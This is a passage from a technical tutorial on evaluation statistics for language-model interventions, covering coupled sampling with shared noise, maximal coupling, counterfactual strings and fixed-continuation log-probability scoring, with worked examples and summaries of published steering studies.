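Coupling adds no computation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch already works this way, so running both conditions with one seed can be enough. But the two runs must use their random numbers in the same order. If a program generates several responses in one batch and one ends early, later tokens can receive different noise in the two runs. Giving each question and position its own named random stream avoids this. The experimenter also needs control of the sampler or access to the next-token probabilities,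 which many hosted services don't provide.

### How many samples coupling saves

Write U for the noise used under one condition and U′ for a separate, independent set. For a fixed question, Corvelo Benz and colleagues relate the two variances as follows:

Var[r₁(U) − r₀(U′)] = Var[r₁(U) − r₀(U)] + 2 · Cov[r₁(U), r₀(U)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores with and without the intervention. Coupling lowers the variance whenever the two scores tend to rise and fall together under the same noise. The paper states this identity with the question also varying at random, but that version needs a correction because using the same questions in both conditions already correlates the scores, even with independent draws. The covariance for a whole benchmark should therefore be calculated within each question and then averaged across questions.

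Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", "yes" is right, and the intervention raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.7. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. With shared noise, a baseline "yes" always stays "yes", because the intervention makes it more likely. The difference is therefore 1 in the 10% of draws where "no" becomes "yes" and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. Reaching a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 coupled pairs instead of 4,500 independent ones. In a case this simple, the experimenter could also read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling.

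Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling lowers the variance in the two-answer case. They also prove it for other single-token answers with one right token, as long as the two models are similar enough. A formula in *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) implies that the second result holds even if the models aren't similar. If the right token has probability p in one condition and q in the other, the chance that both draw it is at least pq / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)). This is more than pq, the chance with independent draws, unless one of the conditions is certain to produce the right token.

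The guarantee fails when the right token differs between conditions. Suppose the intervention reverses the order of two options, so the right answer moves from A to B. If the model picks each letter half the time, shared noise makes it pick the same letter in both conditions, so exactly one of the two answers is right every time. The variance of the difference is then 1, twice what it would be with independent draws.

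Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When they compared Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on MMLU's college computer science questions, coupling needed 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 3.4 points. The reduction was up to 75% for sufficiently similar models. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated under shared noise and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

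If the two conditions have the same sampling variance on a question, the share of samples saved equals the correlation between their scores. Savings should therefore be largest for mild interventions, such as a small fine-tuning step or a weak steering vector, because these should leave the scores most correlated. The MMLU answers were single letters, which suits the method, but the paper reports similar patterns on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and HumanEval, where responses are longer.

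Coupling reduces V_s, the sampling part of the variance, but not V_q, the question part. In the earlier test with 500 questions, V_s was 0.36 and V_q was 0.01. If coupling cut V_s by 75%, one coupled rollout per question and condition would give a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as four independent rollouts. V_q would still keep the standard error from falling below 0.45 points.

### When the score comes from a comparison

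In many evaluations, a person or a judge model compares two responses and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one condition wins. Coupling does change this estimand, because a win depends on which two responses are paired.

In the yes-or-no example with independent draws, the intervention gives the better answer alone in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of comparisons. The baseline does so in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the rest are ties. With shared noise, the intervention wins 10% and the baseline wins none. The intervention leads by 10 points either way. With three or more models, however, the ranking itself can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two questions:

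| Model | Chance of the better answer, question 1 | Chance of the better answer, question 2 | Average chance | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

With independent draws, C ranks first and A last, while with coupled draws, A ranks first and B last. Both rankings come from exact values, so more data would not make them agree. The paper concludes that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may come from the randomness of generation.

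That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because neither ranking contains any sampling error. The independent win rate applies to a user who receives one ordinary response from each model, while the coupled win rate measures how often switching models would improve a response if the noise stayed the same. In this example, the disagreement also depends on how the evaluator treats ties. If a tie counts as half a win, each model's win rate against another is one half plus half the difference between their chances of giving the better answer, with or without coupling. Both methods would then rank A first, C second and B third, the same order as their average chances.

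Counting ties as half a win doesn't solve the problem in general. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose two models each give the three responses equally often. The first model could win every comparison or lose every comparison, depending only on how the responses are paired. An evaluator who uses pairwise judgments therefore has to specify the pairing.

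The effect on real comparisons was smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to 500 user questions from six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. With independent draws, the original had a win rate of 38.6% and its 8-bit version 38.3%, too close to separate. With coupling, the win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. Ties between these two models rose by 24%, which explains part of the fall in both win rates.

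### Long responses and shifted text

The noise table has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so both conditions must use the same vocabulary. Prompt edits, steering vectors and most fine-tuning don't change the vocabulary. For models with different vocabularies, Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both to models that generate text one character at a time. They warn that the approximations in the conversion might not preserve the models' relative performance.

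Long responses are a more common difficulty. As in the earlier calculation, a 1% chance of a mismatch at each token leaves about 13% of 200-token responses identical. If the chance is 0.1%, 82% stay identical over 200 tokens but 37% over 1,000. Responses can differ in wording and still receive the same score, so the benefit doesn't vanish at the first mismatch. But each later token comes from a different context, and the shared noise has less influence on whether the two scores agree.

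Inserted words also misalign the noise. If an intervention adds "Certainly," at the start, every later word shifts by a token or two and receives the noise used at a different position in the baseline. De Mijolla and colleagues address this by reusing noise. Each vocabulary token has its own queue of noise numbers. When the model produces a token, that token takes the next number in its queue. The program rescales the numbers of all the other tokens so that the next draw still follows the model's probabilities exactly. A token that was nearly chosen at one position is therefore likely to be a strong candidate at the next, even if the text has shifted.

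They tested this on 300 questions and reworded versions of them. Recycled noise made the paired responses more similar in meaning at every temperature above zero. Without it, they had to roughly halve the temperature to get the same similarity. This suggests that recycling would help with prompt interventions, but they measured similarity, not the variance of a difference in score. For their best results, they also averaged the model's probabilities over several rewordings, which changes the distribution of responses and therefore the estimand.

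Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of sharing Gumbel noise on long responses, of up to 768 tokens. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with three later checkpoints from reinforcement learning. Sharing the noise token by token gave a standard error 0.83 to 0.88 times that of independent sampling, or about 23 to 32% less variance. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the best results on single-letter answers.

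### Coupling whole responses

Two draws, one from each distribution, can match with probability at most 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A method that reaches this limit is called a maximal coupling, and shared Gumbel noise produces fewer matches than that.

For example, suppose a baseline gives five tokens a probability of 0.2 each, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.1. The chance of drawing the same token under both conditions depends on the method:

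| Method | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 20% |
| One shared random number, inverse transform | 60% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 85% |
| Maximal coupling | 90% |

The inverse transform method divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. Raising the first token's probability shifts the segments after it, so many random numbers pick a different token than before, even among tokens whose probabilities stayed the same.

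*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) gives the exact formula behind the Gumbel figure and proves that the chance of a match is at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), which is 82% here. No method that generates the two draws separately from shared random numbers can guarantee a higher chance. With real next-token distributions, the chance of a match under Gumbel noise was often close to 1 − TV. Generating the draws separately also lets an experimenter produce and store the baseline responses before choosing an intervention.

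A maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both conditions at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the baseline.
2. Use y for the intervention as well, with probability min(1, p₁(y)/p₀(y)).
3. If step 2 does not keep y, draw new responses from the model with the intervention until one passes a test. A response z passes with probability max(0, 1 − p₀(z)/p₁(z)).

The last step supplies exactly the responses that copying leaves too rare, so the intervention keeps its correct distribution.

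The method helps most when it treats the whole response as one item. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each a choice between two words, and the intervention raises the probability of one word from 0.50 to 0.51. With token-by-token coupling, the two models choose the same word 99% of the time at each step, so only 13% of complete responses are identical. Coupling whole responses would make about 89% identical. In a typical response, some tokens have become slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. These changes largely cancel when multiplied together, so the probability of the whole response has usually changed little.

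Copying becomes rare when an intervention changes long responses substantially. The replacement step can also take many attempts. With a total variation distance of 0.01, one draw in a hundred needs a replacement, which takes a hundred attempts on average to find. Wen (2026) shows in *Fast A/B/n Testing* that the average is one attempt per draw at any nonzero distance, because rarer replacements take proportionally more attempts. The expected number of generated responses is therefore the same as with independent sampling, but the number per draw varies unpredictably, and the experimenter must also compute the probability of each copied or proposed response under both conditions.

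### Several conditions and scores that cancel

An experiment often includes several interventions, such as different strengths of one steering vector, and it may be impossible to couple every pair maximally. Suppose one condition produces texts A and B equally often, another B and C, and a third A and C. Any two of these conditions could be coupled to match half the time. But no text belongs to all three, so at most one pair can match in a single draw. The three match rates therefore add up to at most 1, but coupling every pair maximally would require 1.5.

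Wen avoids this conflict by joining the conditions in a tree, a network with no loops, and coupling maximally along each link. In the simplest tree, every intervention links directly to the baseline. A chain could suit increasing strengths of a steering vector, because neighbouring strengths should resemble each other most. When two linked conditions produce the same sample, they can share one score. Each draw therefore needs one score, plus one more for every link whose ends differ. The average number of scores per draw is one plus the sum of the total variation distances along the links.

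Wen tested the tree on twelve models judging pairs of responses in RewardBench and on six combinations of model and prompt answering questions from MMLU-Pro. With similar precision, the tree used about 80% of the scores that separate testing would have needed on RewardBench and about 40% on MMLU-Pro. These models made one fixed choice per question, so the savings came from sharing questions and scores, not from coupling sampled text.

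Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of coupling to sampled text and added a rule called Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition (CAFA). If the baseline and a checkpoint produce the same response to a prompt, its score cancels in their difference, so a judge doesn't need to score it. CAFA adds up how often each distinct response counts for and against the requested differences, and sends the response to the judge only if these counts don't cancel. The estimate is exactly what scoring every response would give, and draws with matching responses still count as differences of zero.

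Which responses need scores depends on what the experimenter wants to report. Suppose one draw gives response A for the baseline and B for the checkpoint, and the next gives B and A. The two differences cancel, so the experimenter can compute the average difference without scoring either response. The standard error depends on how far apart the two scores are, so it requires both. To report the baseline's average score as well, the experimenter has to score every distinct response.

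The paper measured the saving on three lightly fine-tuned versions of each of two small models. It used 32 prompts and 64 draws per prompt, giving 8,192 responses for each model and sampling method. The percentages are the share of distinct responses that the cancellation rule removed after ordinary caching, which already avoids processing the same response to the same prompt twice.

| Sampling method | Qwen2.5-1.5B: scores needed | Removed | SmolLM2-1.7B: scores needed | Removed |
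|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8,133 | 0% | 8,192 | 0% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 5,170 | 4.4% | 1,850 | 39.7% |
| Maximal coupling with the baseline | 1,193 | 55.8% | 213 | 90.1% |
| Tree of maximal couplings | 917 | 63.5% | 192 | 91.1% |

Those versions had received only eight small training steps. In the reinforcement learning runs, the rule removed 60 to 80% of the distinct responses when the target was the gain after 10 steps, but only 6 to 7% when it was the gain after 250. When the target was all three gains, the rule saved 1.5 to 2.1% of the total cost, so most of the advantage in that experiment came from coupling. With 16 draws per prompt, maximal coupling plus CAFA cost 9 to 15% less than independent sampling and had a standard error about a quarter smaller. It reached a given precision with 8 draws instead of 16, for roughly half the cost. That saving is approximate because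 the precision was chosen after the runs had finished and only 4, 8 and 16 draws were tested.

The method requires the models to stay fixed and the experimenter to choose the comparison before buying any scores. It also requires a single stored score for each response, so the error bars leave out variation between repeated marks by the same judge. Maximal coupling also needs the probability of every complete response, which rules out most models available only through an API. The savings depend on prices too. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 16-draw costs with the judge at a quarter of its price, shared Gumbel noise became the cheapest method because it doesn't need replacement draws.

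### Recovering the noise behind an observed text

Coupled sampling generates both responses from known noise. Sometimes the baseline text already exists, and a researcher wants to know how that particular text would have read after an intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, call the answer a counterfactual string. They find it by inferring noise that could have produced the text and then reusing it:

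1. Run the unmodified model over the prompt and the observed text, recording the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw the winning sum (the observed token's logit plus its noise) from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ e^logit. Subtract the observed token's logit to obtain its noise.
3. Draw noise for every other token, keeping only values that leave its sum below the winning one.
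4. Apply the intervention and generate a new response with the recovered noise.

Without an intervention, step 4 returns the observed text. If the baseline model sampled the original text, the new response is an exact sample from the model with the intervention. Researchers can therefore use this method to create coupled pairs from old responses even if nobody saved the random numbers.

Text that the model would not have written needs more care, because the less likely a token was, the more strongly its recovered noise favours it on replay. In the four-word example, the recovered noise averages 1.4 if the observed word is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, and 3.1 if it is "that", which had a probability of 0.08. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use this effect to improve student writing while keeping it close to the original. They multiply the recovered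 noise by an adjustable factor; a larger factor keeps the new text closer to the original. They also replace step 2 with a simpler draw that reproduces the observed text but doesn't follow the exact noise distribution. These changes suit their purpose but would bias an estimate of an intervention's average effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They tested steering vectors, edits to individual facts stored in the weights, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Each intervention was meant to change a specific behaviour, but the counterfactual strings also changed in other ways. For instance, interventions aimed at gender altered completions unrelated to gender.

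Because the noise is the same, such a change does not come from a new random draw, but it may still be an indirect effect of the intervention. If the intervention changes an early word, that word becomes context for everything after it, so a later sentence can change even if the intervention would not have affected it in the original context. Comparing the probabilities of the same fixed text under both conditions would separate direct effects from indirect ones.

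Counterfactual strings also depend on an assumption about how random noise selects each token, which samples of the model's text can't test. In the five-token example, suppose the baseline produced the third token. With Gumbel noise, the intervention leaves it unchanged 91% of the time and otherwise replaces it with the first token, the only one that became more likely. With the inverse transform method, the intervention leaves it unchanged half the time and otherwise replaces it with the second token. The counterfactual outcomes for this draw differ even though each token has the same probability under both methods, both before the intervention and after it.

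Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel version partly on the grounds that it matches a long-established model of human choice, in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the one with the highest total. They also show that if a sampler adds independent noise to each logit, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution to reproduce the softmax probabilities. A researcher can check which sampler the software used to generate a language model's text, but a student's essay did not come from a sampler, so the noise recovered from it depends entirely on the researcher's choice of model.

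## Scoring a fixed continuation

Fixed-continuation scoring, also called teacher forcing, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same text with and without an intervention. Because the model doesn't generate the text, this method avoids random sampling. It also keeps the preceding text the same in both conditions, whereas in a regenerated response each changed word becomes context for the words after it.

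### Calculating the score

1. Choose a continuation, such as "I strongly agree".
2. Append it to the prompt.
3. Run the model over the combined text once without the intervention and once with it, recording the probability of each token of the continuation given everything before it.
4. Add up the log-probabilities of those tokens in each condition.
5. Subtract the baseline's sum from the intervention's.

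Suppose the continuation is three tokens long and the intervention affects only the second:

| Token | Baseline probability | Probability with the intervention | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "strongly" | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.69 |
| "agree" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Whole string | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.69 |

The string's probability doubles, so its log probability rises by 0.69 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A change of d nats multiplies a probability by *e* to the power d.

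One run per condition is enough because the continuation is already written, so the model doesn't have to generate it token by token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), a study of methods for editing facts stored in a model, describes a single forward pass over the question and a prewritten answer. Even if the model would have generated the wrong second token, it predicts the third from the correct one.

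The method can also measure changes in the probability of text that is too unlikely to appear in samples. A particular 50-word paragraph might have a probability of one in 10²⁰, so no realistic number of rollouts would produce it, but two runs of the model, one with the intervention and one without, are enough to show that its probability has doubled.

### The noise that remains

Both runs use the same continuation instead of sampling a new one, so the sampling variance is zero. Repeating the measurement gives the same number, apart from the rounding differences that also affect greedy decoding.

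The result still depends on which prompts and continuations the experimenter chose. Suppose there are N prompts with M continuations each, all picked independently from some wider set. The variance of the average change is then:

Var(estimate) = V_q/N + V_c/(NM)

V_q is the variance between prompts in each prompt's average change, and V_c is the variance in the change between continuations of the same prompt. V_c replaces the sampling variance used for repeated sampling. With one continuation per prompt, if the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the standard error is 0.21 nats for 50 prompts and 0.34 nats for 20.

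The formula doesn't account for anything the continuations all share. If one person or one model wrote them all, they share a style, and an intervention may affect that style differently from the tested model's own style. Adding more continuations by the same writer won't correct this.

### Direct and total effects

The estimand is the average over prompts of

log p₁(y* | x) − log p₀(y* | x) = Σₜ [log p₁(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

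where yₜ is the t-th token of the continuation y*. Each term is the effect of the intervention on the model's conditional probability for one token, with the earlier text held fixed. Statisticians would call it a controlled direct effect. The total effect on a token also includes the indirect route, in which the intervention changes earlier tokens and those change the later ones.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a request with either "Sure" or "Sorry". An intervention raises the probability of "Sure" from 10% to 60%. With or without the intervention, the model complies 90% of the time after "Sure" and never after "Sorry". The rate of compliance rises from 9% to 54%. If an experimenter includes "Sure" in the prompt and scores only the text that follows, the measured change is zero. If the scored continuation includes "Sure", its log-probability rises by 1.79 nats, all of it at the first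 word.

The sum over a complete response measures exactly how much more often the model would write that response, word for word. But the experimenter usually wants to know how often the model would write a response of that kind, and the sum is only indirect evidence of that.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how large a total effect can be. Its method uses a steered model as a teacher, which computes probabilities on text that a student model has already written. The paper also tests the same steering settings while the model generates its own solutions to maths problems. Accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 67.6% to 25.6% for one 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 63.3% to 62.1% for another, which was steered much more weakly. A wrong step early in a solution can spoil everything after it, and supplying the text prevents this. The paper therefore treats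 full generation, continuation from a fixed opening and the student's performance after training as separate tests.

### The argument for using a fixed text

Using the score as a measure of behaviour requires three premises:

1. An intervention can change a model's responses only by changing its next-token probabilities.
2. When both conditions score the same text, no random draw enters the comparison.
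3. The change in the probability of this text represents the change in the model's behaviour.

A model's output is sampled from its next-token probabilities. If an intervention changed none of these probabilities in any context, and the decoding settings stayed the same, the model would behave exactly as before. But the experimenter has to choose which contexts to check, and an intervention could leave the probabilities unchanged on the chosen text while changing them everywhere else.

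Scoring a fixed continuation clearly involves no random draw when the continuation is the whole response. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to score this way, because the probability of the final answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. The experimenter can score the answer without any reasoning, but people don't use the model that way. The experimenter can also supply one fixed piece of reasoning, but this excludes any effect of the intervention on the reasoning. Sampling new reasoning in each condition would bring the noise back.

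Scoring a fixed continuation assumes that the chosen text represents the model's behaviour, which is disputed. The assumption is plausible when an intervention acts on a general tendency. For example, if a steering vector makes a model more willing to accept correction, many sentences expressing willingness should become more likely together, and a few of them could represent the rest.

The change in a fixed continuation's log-probability can be a poor guide to how much an intervention changes behaviour, because log-probability measures proportional change. If an intervention raises a sentence's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the score rises by 2.3 nats, although users will still almost never see the sentence. Raising another sentence's probability from 50% to 90% changes visible behaviour much more but adds only 0.59 nats. The score is also harder to defend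 as a measure of behaviour when someone other than the model wrote the continuation, because the model might never reach the contexts in which the experimenter measures its probabilities.

### Contrastive pairs

A change in the probability of a single text is hard to interpret by itself. If the fixed texts are the baseline's own rollouts, no intervention can raise their average log-probability in expectation, because the baseline's probabilities already fit them best. The expected fall is the KL divergence between the baseline and intervened distributions of responses, which measures how much they differ. It shows that the distribution changed, but not whether the model became more or less polite.

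A common solution is to score two continuations of each prompt, one that matches the target behaviour (y⁺) and one that opposes it (y⁻). The experimenter computes the log-odds in each condition and subtracts:

[log p₁(y⁺ | x) − log p₁(y⁻ | x)] − [log p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x)]

An intervention that lowered the probability of both texts by the same factor would score zero. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this kind of log-odds and calls them preference log-odds. When each continuation is a single token, the log-odds equal the difference between the two tokens' logits.

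The baseline is easy to leave out of the formula. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scores steering by the log-probability of a long-term choice minus that of an immediate one, averaged over 20 held-out prompts. A positive score means that the steered model favours the long-term choice, but the unsteered model may have favoured it too. The effect of the steering is the score at the chosen strength minus the score at a strength of zero.

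Log-odds can also hide a collapse in the probability of both answers. Suppose a model gives "keep" a probability of 0.60 and "stop" 0.30, and steering changes these to 0.02 and 0.04. The log-odds in favour of "stop" rise by 1.39 nats, which looks like a success, but the model is now less likely to answer "stop" and gives some other response 94% of the time. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which steers a small model's answers to questions about shutdown, tracks the total probability of the two valid answers for this reason.

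Even with pairs, the effect can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of questions with two possible answers. For each question, they fitted a line to the model's preference at seven steering strengths and took its slope as the effect. In several sets, steering moved the preference in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. An average would have hidden this. Because the scores involve no sampling, more rollouts would not have reduced this variation.

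Part of the variation came from the format. On some sets of questions the vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they built the vectors, but the bias remained. Averaging over both orders of the answers keeps this bias from favouring one condition, though the average doesn't show the effect in either order alone.

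### Length

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used evaluation software, lists four ways to score answers of different lengths in a blog post on multiple-choice tests:

- The plain sum of the token log-probabilities, which favours short answers.
- The sum divided by the number of tokens.
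- The sum divided by the number of bytes, which are the units in which computers store text.
- The sum minus the log-probability the model gives the same answer without the prompt. This measures how much the prompt raises the answer's probability, and requires another run of the model.

Dividing the log-probability by length changes only the size of the measured effect for a single continuation, but it can also change the sign for a contrastive pair of unequal length. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-probability of a 4-token matching text by 1 nat and that of a 20-token opposing text by 2 nats. Using total log-probabilities, the log-odds move 1 nat towards the matching text. Per token, the matching text loses 0.25 nats and the opposing text loses 0.10, so the score moves 0.15 nats towards the opposing text.

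The plain sum is easy to interpret because it gives the ratio between the probabilities of the two strings. But over a long text, it can also include many small changes unrelated to the behaviour. A per-token average dilutes these along with the change that matters, and it doesn't correspond to the probability of any response. Using pairs of equal length avoids the conflict, since the sum and the average then have the same sign.

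If the intervention edits the prompt, subtracting the answer's log-probability without the prompt doesn't change the estimated effect. The subtracted term is the same in both conditions and cancels, so the extra run is unnecessary. A steering vector or fine-tuning can change that term, and the estimand then becomes the intervention's effect on how much the prompt raises the answer's log-probability. An intervention that made the word "Paris" more likely everywhere could then score zero.

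### Tokens

A model scores text token by token, so the result also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it. A prompt ending in "Answer:" should therefore continue with the single token " Paris". If an edit leaves an extra space at the end of the prompt, the continuation has to begin with "Paris" without its space, which may be much less likely. The measured effect would then come partly from the space. The experimenter can avoid this by checking that the continuation splits into the same tokens in both conditions.

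Average log-probabilities per token aren't directly comparable between models with different tokenisers. If two models give a sentence the same log-probability of −6, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into four, their averages per token are −2 and −1.5. For this reason, EleutherAI's software reports the average per byte instead. Steering vectors, prompt edits and most fine-tuning keep the same tokeniser, so the problem arises mainly in comparisons between different models.

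A continuation's probability covers every response that starts with it, unless the continuation includes the token that marks the end of a response. Without that token, the score for "12" includes the probability of responses such as "12.5" and "12 is a common wrong answer".

### Competition between wordings

In the earlier example with "The answer is 12", an intervention changed the probability of one wording but not the expected score. The two can also move in opposite directions. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and three longer ways of agreeing have a total of 0.10. An intervention that makes answers longer changes these to 0.15 and 0.35. The total probability of agreeing rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but the log-probability of "Yes" falls by 0.69 nats. A contrastive pair doesn't solve this, because "No" may lose a different share of its probability to its own longer forms.

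The experimenter can list several wordings, add their probabilities (not their log-probabilities) and take the logarithm of the total. In this example, the total rises from 0.40 to 0.50, a gain of 0.22 nats. This works well for short answers, but a paragraph has too many possible wordings to list, and the missing ones may be those that the intervention made more common.

Many experiments avoid the competition by asking the model to answer with a letter. Each option then has only one natural wording, but the experiment measures the intervention's effect on multiple-choice answers, which may differ from its effect when the model writes freely.

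### A steering test on Llama 2

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to combine fixed texts with more natural prompts. It proposed that a test of steering should use open-ended prompts like those the model will face in use, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours, and compare the result with an unsteered baseline.

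One of their examples shows why a sampled response can miss an effect. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The sampled response was to wait. But steering had raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39, the same as that of "latter", the word the model sampled. In the baseline, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely next words.

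Pres and colleagues' main test used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers measured the likelihood of both, with and without steering, then rescaled each condition by the midpoint between its most likely opposing text and its least likely matching text. They reported results for the 25%, 50% and 75% of texts on which the baseline tended least towards the target behaviour.

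The table below gives results for two steering methods. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts selected parts of the network in a direction associated with truthful answers. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the average difference between the activations for matching and opposing answers to multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives the changes for 25%, 50% and 75% of the texts, in that order. Positive numbers in both columns mean success.

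| Target of the steering | Rise for matching texts | Fall for opposing texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 |
| Less hallucination (CAA) | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.06 |
| More hallucination (CAA) | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Corrigibility (CAA) | −0.01, −0.001, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.003 |
| Short-sightedness (CAA) | −0.02, −0.03, −0.03 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
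| Sycophancy (CAA) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.003 |

ITI separated truthful from untruthful texts in both directions. Steering away from hallucination worked mainly by making false statements less likely. The vector for short-sightedness made both kinds of text less likely, but reduced the likelihood of the opposing texts more. This would have looked like a modest success in a single contrastive score, so it is useful to report the two halves separately. The sycophancy vector, which Pres and colleagues tested on truthful and hallucinated statements, had almost no effect. They conclude that some steering methods work less well than earlier reports claimed.

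The smaller numbers in the table are hard to interpret, because a quarter of 50 texts is only 12 or 13 and the table gives no standard errors. The midpoint used for rescaling depends on two extreme texts, so one odd continuation can shift every score in its condition. The choice of texts also matters, because an intervention that only narrowed the spread within each group would raise the least likely matching texts and lower the most likely opposing ones. It would then score well without favouring the behaviour overall.

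Pres and colleagues also give an example of steering that worked in one question format and failed in another. They used a system prompt stating that the model was not controllable, and steered the model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change it. They then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose A when given the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". When the question had no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

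This is a good reason to test in the format people will use, but it is weak evidence that the format caused the difference. The paper shows one response per format, sampled at temperature 1 with one random seed, and no unsteered responses to the same questions. If the steered model had a 50% chance of agreeing in each format, the two responses would still differ half the time. Scoring the same two replies in both formats, or sampling 50 responses in each, would have shown whether the format caused the difference.

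Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't cover the whole next-token distribution and that GPT-4's continuations may not resemble anything Llama 2 would write. They consider the second problem less serious because they compare the same texts before and after steering. Subtracting the scores does cancel out how improbable a text was to begin with, but the comparison still relies on the contested premise that the intervention acts on that text as it would on the model's own writing.

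### Scoring the correct answer

If a question has a known correct answer, the experimenter can use it as the fixed text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* with models whose intermediate reasoning steps are lists of numbers instead of words. The models took six of these steps before answering. The researchers replaced one step with zeros and measured how much this changed the model's predictions at a later step.

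To measure the change, they supplied the correct answer in a fixed template, such as "The answer is" followed by the number. At each answer token, they used KL divergence to compare the model's full next-token distributions with and without the zeroed step, then averaged the results. They chose this over sampling answers because sampling noise could hide one step's influence on another, especially when answers are short.

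On GSM8K, the maths word problems, most of the influence in ordinary written reasoning passed from each step to the next. In the models with hidden reasoning, it often skipped to a later step. This pattern would have been hard to find from the final answers alone, because for several of the models, zeroing a step changed the final answer on only about 10 to 20% of the problems.

A large KL divergence doesn't show whether the correct answer became more or less likely. After the first token of the answer, the measure compares only what the model would predict if it had written the correct answer so far. So if zeroing a step changed one wrong answer to another that began with the same wrong digit, the measure would not detect the change.

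Li and colleagues also found that two ways of reading the same hidden steps gave different results. On yes-or-no questions, they measured how much support the less favoured answer still had at each step. When they scored the fixed answers, the model seemed to have settled on one early, but a probe, which estimates the answer from the hidden state, showed substantial support for both until the last step. More data would not resolve this difference, because the probe measures what information the hidden state contains, while the fixed-answer scores measure how likely the model is to write each answer at that point.

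### Which models allow it

Fixed-continuation scoring requires the log-probabilities of every token in a text the experimenter supplies. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can get these. Steering vectors and patched activations already need access to the network's internals, so scoring adds no further requirement for them. The requirement matters most for prompt edits on commercial models.

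Many commercial interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens the model has generated, often with a few of the most likely alternatives. That is enough to compare "A" with "B" as the first token of a reply. To score a longer text, the experimenter must also be able to supply the start of the reply, known as prefilling, and request one position at a time. A 50-token continuation would take 50 requests per condition, and the method fails if any token in the continuation is not among those returned.

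The largest companies now restrict both features on their leading models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Even with reasoning turned off, developers using earlier models received the log-probability of the generated token but often got server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives, according to the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

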